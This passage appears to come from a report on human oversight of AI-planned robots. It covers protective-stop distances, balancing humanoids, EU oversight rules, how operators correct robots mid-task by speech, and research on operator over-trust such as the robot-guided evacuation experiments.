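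Reliability also matters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 0.25 m per second. All other robots are Class II, including an arm that moves at 1 m per second. The safety functions of Class II robots must reach "performance level d", which means they average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

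Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence just by running the system would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. Safety engineers instead calculate the rate from the components' known failure rates and the way the components check each other. For the Siemens emergency stop, the result is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. Engineers have no accepted way to do this calculation for a language model, whose errors depend on the wording of the prompt and the contents of the scene. An update to the model could also change its behaviour and make earlier tests irrelevant.

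The stop also has to protect people from the planner's errors. If the detector misses a colleague, the planner may send the robot straight towards them, and for the same reason it will not order a stop. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so it doesn't need to recognise the colleague as a person.

A language model can still request a stop as an extra precaution, for example when a camera image shows a puddle on the floor. But the model must not be able to block or cancel a stop from the safety system. Obi and colleagues applied this principle in SafeGate, whose planner cannot override a halt.

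### How much distance a protective stop needs

A robot can't stop instantly, so the scanner has to trigger the stop while the person is still some distance away. In 2016, ISO published a formula for this distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. In 2025, it moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2 and dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe next to people while carrying a sponge may not be safe while carrying open solvent.

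*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance, the closest a person may come before the robot has to start stopping. The other terms are:

- Sh: how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops
- Sr: how far the robot travels before it begins to brake
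- Ss: how far the robot travels while braking
- C: how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them
- Zd and Zr: the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot

For constant speeds, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates the first two terms as follows:

Sh = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time)

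Sr = robot's speed × reaction time

Suppose the colleague walks towards the workshop robot at 1.6 m per second while the robot drives towards them at 1 m per second. The safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The margins C, Zd and Zr add up to 0.3 m.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
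| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | given | 0.15 m |
| Margins | given | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. A related standard, ISO 13855, sets the speed at 1.6 m per second for a walking person and 2 m per second for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 m per second because its workspace was small. In the workshop, that assumption would reduce the distance to 0.87 m, which is 0.32 m too short for a colleague walking at 1.6 m per second. The 0.5 m stopping limit in the humanoid benchmark described earlier would also be too short here, because the colleague would walk 0.64 m before the robot stopped.

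A robot that stopped fully every time someone came near would get little done, so many systems slow it down first. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. Between the two boundaries, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the person's distance:

speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

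Here d is the robot's distance from the person, and d₀ and d₁ are the distances at which the protective and warning fields end. If the protective field ends at 1.2 m and the warning field at 2.2 m, the robot moves at half speed when it is 1.7 m from the person and stops at 1.2 m.

The protective distance can also change with the robot's speed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each section of a robot arm with a virtual sphere, which grows as the arm speeds up and shrinks as it slows down. The software recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11% longer with this method than it would have without safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional system that adjusted the robot's speed to the person's distance.

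A protective stop prevents collisions, but it doesn't check whether the robot is stopping in a safe place. Suppose the robot carries the open can of solvent towards the side bench, where the colleague is using the grinder. The scanner detects the colleague and stops the robot just over a metre away, which leaves the solvent close to the sparks until someone moves it.

### What a watching operator can prevent

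If the scanner is missing or has failed, the operator has to notice the danger, decide what to do and press the button. The delay depends on the error and on what else the operator is doing. If it is 1.5 seconds, the robot travels another 1.5 m, which raises the required distance from 1.19 m to 2.69 m. If the colleague also keeps walking towards the robot, they cover another 2.4 m, and the total reaches 5.09 m. Few workshops have that much clear floor around a robot, so an operator with an emergency button cannot replace a protective stop.

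The operator can do more about errors that take several seconds to cause harm. At 1 m per second, the robot travels 1.75 m between the moment the error becomes visible and the moment it stops:

1.5 m (operator) + 0.1 m (safety system) + 0.15 m (braking) = 1.75 m

If the robot starts carrying the open can to the solvent cabinet 4 m away, an alert operator can stop it before it gets halfway. The operator can also stop it on the way to the side bench if the bench is far enough away. A person is most useful in these cases because the scanner does not detect sparks or check whether the can has a lid.

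At the bench, a gripper moving at 1 m per second reaches a wrong bottle 40 cm away in less than half a second, too soon for the operator to stop it. Slowing the arm to 0.2 m per second cuts the stopping distance, including travel during the operator's delay, to about 33 cm, so the operator could stop the gripper just before it reaches the bottle.

Some accidents happen too fast for the operator or the scanner to prevent. A can that slips from the gripper a metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds, and stopping the arm would not stop its fall. The only protection against a spill is to put the lid on first, and the operator can check that the plan includes this step before the robot moves.

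### When cutting the power makes things worse

A wheeled arm is usually stable without power because its brakes lock the joints and its base stays in place, but the object in its gripper may be less secure. A suction gripper can drop its load when the pump stops, and an arm that stops while pouring may leave the bottle tilted. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, and addresses hazards from gravity and stored energy. For an arm carrying an open can of solvent, a smooth category 1 stop would generally be better than a sudden category 0 stop.

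A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power while it walks makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The usual safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which isn't true of a balancing robot. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap."

A humanoid can't simply freeze, either. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. It may lose its balance if it brakes too hard, so a slower stop is sometimes safer.

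Ding and colleagues built a test cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that picked up and put down a cube in a space of 3 m by 1.5 m. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams, monitored the open side. When a person or the robot broke a beam, a fail-safe controller sent a wireless stop command, and the robot's own balancing software brought it to a standstill. Sensing, processing and transmission took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. They put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 m. If the wireless message took 0.192 seconds, the longest delay the system tolerates, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

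They also cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be just over one in five. The team left full measurements of stopping distance and false stops for later work.

The light curtain and the fail-safe controller can meet existing standards, but the balancing software has no established failure rate. The onboard computer that receives the G1's stop command isn't safety-rated either. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a safety rating for the whole system. They tentatively compare its stop to category 1, but a robot that needs power to stay standing is closer to category 2, which does not qualify as an emergency stop.

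Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell when communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on the robot itself, to intervene if the main control system had a software fault or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop and a control pendant for people on site. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the onboard controller's rating as performance level d. The company still kept its robots behind barriers because these measures weren't enough to protect people nearby.

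Agility unveiled its successor, Digit 5, in September 2026. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves, which could help a colleague who has not seen the plan. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A robot close to the floor has less far to fall and probably needs less active balancing to stay there.

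The robot can lower itself safely only if it detects the person early enough and has power and working balance software on the way down. Any load in its hands also has to come down safely. The detection relies on AI, but on a dedicated system for finding people rather than a language-model planner. Agility says the performance of such AI has to be measurable and its failures detectable, but it gives no detection rate for Digit 5.

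Agility is aiming for "cooperative safety", which means that people and robots can share a space at a safe distance without barriers. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* distinguishes this from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. Digit 5 may therefore not be suitable for handing tools to a colleague. According to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026), Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027 and will work with a handheld pendant that lets a supervisor stop it immediately.

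Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes the Italian company's humanoid as covered in a sensor skin that measures contact, force and proximity, with safety controls that are independent of its AI. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

None of the existing standards fully covers these robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industry. Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Agility and other companies are contributing to it.

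ISO lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, an early stage at which the contents can still change. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. A second part will cover how companies install and use them. The draft excludes potentially explosive environments, including those with flammable vapour, and inherently dangerous loads, such as acids. The finished standard would therefore probably not cover a humanoid carrying open solvent past a grinder.

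### What EU law asks of the operator

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to understand its limitations, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. A stop button alone is therefore not enough to meet the requirements. On a balancing robot, the button also has to do more than cut the power, because a power cut can make the robot fall.

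These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which are now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only certain provisions of the AI Act will apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission has to transfer the relevant high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through additional legislation that applies from 2 August 2028. Until the Commission has written this legislation, robot manufacturers can't know exactly what form their Article 14 duties will take.

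It is also unclear whether a planner would count as high-risk. The amendments narrow the term "safety component" so that it generally excludes AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient, but AI can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer might argue that the workshop planner only organises tasks and that the scanner provides the safety. The open can of solvent is a good counterexample, because a planning error could start a fire without triggering the scanner.

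The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the older Machinery Directive. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other protective measures. Machines that operate with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times so that the machines remain safe.

The regulation also requires an autonomous mobile machine to alert its remote supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may start or stop the machine remotely, or send it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area where it moves and works, directly or through cameras. An operator in another room would therefore need to see the side bench and the grinder, as well as the robot, before restarting it.

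## Correcting the robot in words while it works

Suppose the workshop system has matched "the solvent" to the coolant bottle. That bottle is already capped, so the planner left out the step of pressing a lid on. The robot has put the tools away, opened the cabinet, driven back to the bench and picked up the bottle when the operator says, "Not that bottle, the other one."

A human helper would put the bottle down, close the solvent can and take the can instead. To do the same, the robot's software has to classify the request, bring the arm to a safe state, update its record of what the robot has done, change the rest of the plan, check the new plan and resume. A mistake in one of these steps could leave the coolant in the cabinet or cause the robot to carry the open can across the room.

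### Stop, correction or new task

An operator's sentence may mean that the robot needs to stop immediately, even if it doesn't contain the word "stop" or any verb. Corrections can be even less direct. In the tests for *Robix* (2025), a model that handles both conversation and planning, a user asks the robot to clear a table, then says "I still need it" as the robot puts a glass in a box. Another says "I am allergic to caffeine" as the robot puts coffee in a shopping basket. Software that only looks for command words would miss both corrections.

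Some of what an operator says should not change what the robot does. *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service voice agents, classes "mm-hm", "yeah" and "right" as filler, after which the agent should carry on exactly where it left off. In a workshop, however, an operator might also say "right" to give a direction.

Older robots stopped before interpreting what a person said, which made the speech easier to classify. *ExpressMM* (2026) reports that when a person stopped the service robot CoBot and began to speak, the robot treated this as an interruption, then classified the words as a question, a cancellation or a new task.

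*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to start each output with a marker that means "reply", "act" or "halt". One copy of the model controls the robot while a second processes new speech and can interrupt the first. On a humanoid robot, the system halted in all 30 emergency-stop trials and switched tasks in 28 of 30. The failed switches happened because the model treated a new instruction as conversation, so the robot answered but did not change tasks. An operator who hears a reply may assume the correction has worked. Thirty successful halts are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, so a spoken halt can't replace the emergency stop.

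The right response to a new instruction also depends on what the robot is doing. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) built *CIRRA*, a system that can merge the instruction into the current plan, leave it until later, ask for clarification or interrupt. They tested it on 120 written scenarios, many of them in pairs where almost the same words called for different responses. With a small language model, CIRRA chose correctly in 74.2% of scenarios, compared with 44.2% for the best plan-rewriting method. A larger model raised CIRRA's score to 91.6%. Most of the small model's errors began with a misread instruction, and the majority ended in a question instead of a wrong action.

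"The other one" is hard to interpret because the solvent is in a can, so a search for another bottle might find nothing on the bench, or find one on a shelf across the room. CIRRA asks when the action or the location is unclear, but it does not check which of two objects in the same place the user means. The workshop robot would need to confirm the object by asking, "The red can?"

### Reaching a safe state

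A robot that is holding a closed bottle can pause almost anywhere. One that is halfway through pouring cannot. CIRRA therefore gives every skill one of three settings:

- **Immediate:** the robot may pause at any time.
- **Safe point:** the robot continues to the next predefined safe point, then pauses.
- **Uninterruptible:** the robot finishes the skill before the new instruction takes effect.

In 125 trials with a humanoid working at two tables, CIRRA interrupted at the correct moment every time, while the best competing method averaged 51.6%. The competing methods lacked CIRRA's settings, so the comparison mainly shows that having them helps. Zhang and colleagues also excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object, though operators are likely to speak up when that happens.

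The third setting causes trouble when the operator is correcting the skill in progress. If the robot is pouring solvent into the wrong container, waiting for it to finish makes the spill or mix-up worse. The operator then needs a stop that works regardless of these settings.

When the task changes, VITA-E plays the robot's stored movements backwards until the robot is back in its initial pose. In the workshop, this might return the coolant bottle to the bench, as the operator wants. But reversing a pour doesn't bring the liquid back, and a colleague may have stepped into the space the arm has just left.

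### Updating the record and the remaining plan

The workshop robot's record now wrongly lists "pick up the solvent" as done. It should show that the gripper holds the coolant, the can of solvent is open on the bench and the cabinet door is open.

If the software only changes the name of the object, the next step becomes "place the red can in the cabinet", and the robot delivers the coolant anyway. If the software adds a step to pick up the can, the gripper is already full. If the robot puts the bottle down first, it then carries the can without a lid, because the planner left out that step for a bottle that was already closed. The correct remaining plan is:

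1. put the coolant bottle back on the bench
2. press the lid onto the solvent can
3. pick up the can
4. drive to the cabinet and place the can on the lower shelf
5. close the cabinet door

CIRRA could not produce this plan by its usual method, because it inserts new steps and keeps all the old ones in order. This protects the rest of the plan, whereas one competing method dropped or reordered pending steps in 84 of the 120 scenarios. But a correction often has to remove or replace a step, so CIRRA's method is better suited to additions, such as "bring me the tape as well".

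*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, IWSDS workshop, 2026) measures how well language models revise a plan already under way. Its dataset contains 484 typed instructions to a virtual household robot. The robot paused after every action so that the user could let it continue or type something else. In 77 cases, the user gave a new instruction partway through a plan, 39 times after a successful step and 38 after a failed one.

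The researchers gave two fairly small models ten similar examples and counted an answer as correct only if every action and object matched the reference.

| When the user gave the instruction | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with no earlier plan | 57.5% | 61.6% |
| After a plan had finished successfully | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| After a plan's final step had failed | 78.4% | 59.5% |
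| Before the first step of a new plan | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Partway through, after a successful step | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Partway through, after a failed step | 42.4% | 30.3% |

The last two rows are each based on fewer than 40 instructions, and exact matching penalises harmless differences. Larger models would probably do better. Even so, both models performed worst in the situation where an operator corrects a robot while it works.

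A language model can plan a correction wrongly even when its record of the robot's state is accurate. In one example, a user had the robot pick up an egg and carry it to the counter, then typed "actually take it to the pot". The record listed the egg as in the robot's hand, but the model's new plan began by picking it up again, and the user had to delete that step.

The models did better when they could output a label meaning "continue from here" and have ordinary software fill in the remaining steps, instead of copying out the rest of the plan. Without the label, gpt-5-mini's accuracy after a successful step fell from 50.0% to 23.7%, and Qwen's fell from 50.0% to 21.1%. Copying is unreliable even in easy conditions. When the researchers included the test case and its correct answer among the examples, gpt-5-mini still got 12% of the instructions wrong.

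The users were four of the paper's authors. They never interrupted the robot in the middle of an action, so the dataset has no examples of interruptions while the arm is moving or a lid is half pressed. They confirmed or corrected each plan before the robot ran it, but a later review found they had missed some errors in plans for interrupted tasks.

The room may also change without the robot detecting it. *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback* (Fu, Jauw and Sridharan, 2025) describes a simulated household assistant that tried to pick up coffee that was no longer there. The failed grasp triggered a diagnosis, and the assistant offered juice instead. In the workshop, a colleague might move the can while the robot is paused. Taking a new camera image before the robot resumes would be safer than waiting for a grasp to fail.

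### Checking the plan and resuming

A corrected plan needs the same checks as the original. The original plan passed the rule that the lid must be on whenever the robot carries the solvent, because the system had matched "solvent" to a closed bottle. Once the match is corrected to the open can, any plan in which the robot carries the can without its lid fails that rule. Software that checks only the changed step could miss the violation.

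The correction may be wrong. If the label faced away from the operator and the robot had in fact picked up the solvent, "the other one" would make it swap the right item for the wrong one. CIRRA has a language model reject instructions that conflict with the current plan. This raised its accuracy on waste-handling tasks by 40 percentage points, but lowered it by 30 on fetching tasks because the model also rejected valid requests to deliver several items together. A less drastic safeguard is for the robot to stop at once, state its new plan and wait for the operator to confirm: "I'll put down the coolant, close the red can and take that. Go ahead?"

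A robot can complete its task while ignoring what the operator said along the way. In a test of *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a humanoid guide to stop immediately and wait until asked to continue. HODAgent did so, but a standard agent called ReAct failed the assessment of whether it had respected the interruption. Both agents reached every destination, so counting completed tasks would have given them the same perfect score.

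Fu and colleagues' assistant lets people correct it before it acts. A language model predicts the user's next task, such as switching on a lamp after fetching a book, from past requests and the state of the home. The assistant displays the prediction and pauses briefly so that the user can revise or reject it, and the robot goes ahead if the user does nothing. Someone who has looked away therefore accepts the task by default, so the pause is a weaker check than requiring approval.

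The first prediction was right 21.6% of the time. Accuracy reached 92.9% with stored knowledge, repeated prompts and human feedback, but the researchers don't report how much the human feedback contributed by itself. All the results come from simulation. Users can also intervene during or after a task and ask the assistant to restore an earlier state. It can reverse some actions, such as moving a newspaper, but not others, such as making coffee.

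### Words, pointing and numbers

Words work well for stating a condition, such as "put the lid on first", but poorly for specifying an amount. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, by Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, illustrates this with a user who revises a plan by voice before it runs. The system had used a video of a person to plan how to pour water, but had misjudged the height of the spout, so the jug hit the glass. The user asked it to pour without touching the glass and then tilt the jug back. The language model made both changes, and the robot poured successfully. This was a pilot test with one researcher as the user.

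When the researcher asked for less water without giving an angle, the model reduced the final tilt from 90 to 60 degrees. Merlo and colleagues then tried 20 wordings of requests for more or less water, and judged 17 of the results satisfactory. The model's angles and times varied with the wording. "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?" is a request for more water, but the robot poured less, possibly because the sentence contained the word "less".

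In the cleaning-plan test mentioned earlier, the ten users rated three of the 24 revisions unsatisfactory. Each time, they restored the previous plan and tried again. An undo button is useful because a second spoken correction would otherwise build on the faulty plan. But the button restores only the plan, so it is much less useful once the robot has moved.

An operator who knows the right value should be able to enter it, as SHRIMP's users can before the robot moves. When the operator means "the other one", pointing at the container is quicker and clearer than describing it, if the two containers are further apart than the pointing error. A good correction might combine pointing at the can, saying "close it first", and setting the arm's speed on a slider.

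### When the words don't change the movement

A correction that changes the plan may still have little effect on a vision-language-action model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, distinguish instructions about what to do ("take the red can") from instructions about how to do it ("grip it lower down"). They tested the second kind by collecting failed attempts at simulated tasks and rerunning each with new random numbers, with a correction added to the instruction, and with the same correction reversed, so that "left" became "right".

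Across three general-purpose models, plain retries fixed 28.2% of the failures, corrections fixed 12.8%, and reversed corrections fixed 11.8%. The comparison slightly favors retries, because the corrected runs kept the random numbers that had led to the failure. But corrections worked about as well when reversed, which suggests that the models made little use of their content. Two models designed to follow instructions more closely showed no clear benefit from corrections either.

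Park and colleagues suspected that the arm followed corrections poorly because its training data usually had only one instruction for a whole task. They added a sentence to each segment of the data describing its movement, such as moving left or closing the gripper. After this training, the arm moved in the direction of the correction in about 84% of cases, up from about 53%, which was close to the 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve. The models also failed on unfamiliar kinds of instruction. When they were told to approach a carrot from one side because an invisible barrier blocked the other, the arm passed over the barrier in every successful run.

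The tests used short tasks, one type of arm, and corrections written by a language model. An operator should still watch whether the movement changes after a correction such as "a bit lower". If it doesn't, taking over is likely to work better than repeating the correction.

### Making a correction last

One way to spare operators from repeating a correction is to store it as text. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) describes DROC, an early system that turned corrections into general knowledge and retrieved it for later tasks. DROC needed fewer corrections than the methods it was compared with.

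Stoyanchev and colleagues store each situation with the user's words and the correct plan, then add the most similar cases to later prompts. gpt-5-mini did slightly better with five similar examples (67.2%) than with 40 random ones from the same type of situation (65.7%).

The other approach is to train on the correction. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used one model to issue short instructions and another to carry them out. A person's spoken corrections temporarily replaced the first model's instructions. These live corrections raised success on long two-armed tasks, such as packing a bag, from 15% to 50%. After the first model was trained on the corrections, the robot succeeded 45% of the time without live corrections. The second model stayed the same, so a correction could only trigger movements that model had already learned.

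Recent systems also learn from takeovers, although these are often flawed. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled back their hands as they adjusted to a humanoid's pose. A model trained to imitate the takeovers did worse than the model it started from. ROVE instead estimates which movements bring the task closer to completion and gives those more weight. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

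*BEE* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single movement. It predicts how much human corrections vary in each direction and weights each direction by 1/variance. For example, people correcting a robot as it lowers a lid might all centre the lid the same way but approach from different heights. The robot would then follow their sideways corrections closely and have more freedom over height.

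### Corrections applied too widely

An operator who says "not that bottle, the other one" hasn't specified what the robot should learn from the correction. The software could store it as "the solvent is in the red can", which is useful until someone refills the can with something else, or as "never pick up the coolant bottle", which would stop the robot from fetching coolant when someone needs it.

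DROC's tests covered corrections about users' preferences, the robot's limits, common sense and the scene. A preference may apply to only one person, and the position of a can may change within the hour. A stored correction should therefore include the user, object and place it applies to, and operators should be able to read and delete it. They can't do that with a correction trained into a model's parameters.

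Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, limit each correction explicitly. A person takes over, fixes the problem and describes the reason, such as keeping a mug upright when placing it. A language model turns this into a small program that scores possible movements:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the mug, it could be 1 only during placement, when the correction cost would penalise tilting. The task cost, weighted by λ, keeps the robot making progress. When the gate is 1 and the movement is bad enough to cross a threshold, the software generates several possible movements, predicts their results and picks the one with the lowest cost, without changing the underlying model.

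In simulation, training directly on the takeovers helped when objects were in the same positions as during the correction, but not when they had moved. OopsieRecover worked in both cases. On one task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for the model trained on the takeovers. On a real robot arm, it completed 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next best method.

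The gate could still trigger the correction too often. Bahety and colleagues set the threshold low enough that the correction would trigger on every recorded takeover, which makes misses less likely but false triggers more likely. When they steered the robot towards a collision in ten new scenes, the correction triggered and prevented it each time. They don't report a similar test of how often it triggers when nothing is wrong.

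These programs also work from the positions and shapes of objects and do not explicitly represent physical properties that the camera can't detect, such as whether the contents of the red can are flammable. "Keep that away from the grinder" could become a rule about distance, but the robot would apply it to the next container of solvent only if something other than shape identified the contents.

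## Why operators trust a robot too much or too little

An operator who can stop and correct a robot still has to judge when to do so. In the workshop, an operator who trusts the planner too much approves the plan without checking which container the planner has matched to "the solvent". An operator who trusts it too little keeps stopping the arm when nothing is wrong, or gives up on the robot and carries the can by hand.

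### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. This attitude influences how much an operator actually relies on a robot, but does not fully determine it. An operator with doubts may approve a plan because another robot is waiting, and one who trusts the robot may still do a small job by hand because that is easier than instructing it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show how carefully someone checks plans.

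Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment. For example, an operator whose trust is specific might see the gripper drop a can and doubt the gripper but not the planner.

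Resolution, or how well an operator's trust distinguishes sound plans from faulty ones, matters a great deal at an approval gate. Suppose 80% of a robot's plans are sound, and an operator approves 80% of all plans at random. The operator's overall trust matches the robot's reliability, but they reject only 20% of the faulty plans, along with 20% of the sound ones.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the two kinds of inappropriate reliance: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or rejecting it. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

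### What makes people check less

A long run of successes is probably the most common cause of too much trust. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a trip, during which they couldn't check on the cat, and a dull drive to a village where they could check and call for help if necessary. As the robot kept succeeding, trust rose quickly and people checked less often. In the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had chosen the trips.

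The cat was imaginary and checking meant giving up a treat, so boredom may explain part of the decline. But operators also have more useful work to do than reading sound plans. Even 21 successful days in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% a day. Operators can also infer little about one kind of task from successes at another, since a robot that has put away hundreds of spanners may never have had to tell solvent from coolant.

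Fluent explanations can have a similar effect. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a robot direct participants one way in a simulated emergency while a crowd went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. This is useful if the robot is right, but a wrong explanation can be just as fluent, as in the RoboCritics tests.

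The robot's body may also affect how much operators trust it. The research agenda *Overtrusting robots* argues that humanlike robots invite a kind of trust that an arm in a car factory does not. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in staged emergencies were more inclined to follow a robot into obvious danger if it looked human. The paper describes a virtual-reality experiment to examine this, with a humanoid, a less humanlike robot, and a control condition in which the robot switches itself off, but it gives no results for the comparison. A planner that confuses two bottles will do so whether it controls a humanoid or an arm on wheels, so operators have no reason to check a humanoid's plans less carefully.

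A second task can make an operator check a robot less without changing how much they trust it. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, along with the automation's reliability, its consistency and how noticeable its status indicators are. An operator answering another robot's request for help may miss the arm reaching for the coolant, even if they trust neither robot.

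### The robot that people followed into the smoke

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots added time pressure. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, led each volunteer to a conference room.
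2. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice.
3. The volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey and read an article.
4. Smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm.
5. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in.

In the main comparison, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it.

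Smaller tests of other failures brought the total number of volunteers to 42. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it in the emergency. They questioned the robot only when it made an obvious error during the emergency. Even then, some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result is weaker evidence of over-trust than it first appears. Smoke filled the familiar route, so going the other way was not clearly a mistake. Participants also knew they were in an experiment and may have doubted that the fire was real. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, by one of the original researchers (Wagner, 2021), discusses how hard it is to stage an emergency that is both convincing and safe. The group that had seen the robot fail was small.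 If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the true share of people who would follow it could still be as low as about 80%.

Simulations by the same research group produced different results. Robinette (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) tested 480 people in a simulated online emergency with a 40-second countdown. The robot first led them to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight around an office. The table shows how many people followed the robot when it then led them to an exit.

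| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

Each group had about 60 people, so the difference between 75% and 60% could be due to chance, but the drop from 45% to 12% is too large for that. That drop suggests that a memorable failure matters most when people have another source of guidance. Far fewer people followed robots that stood still and pointed, between 2% and 27% depending on the condition.

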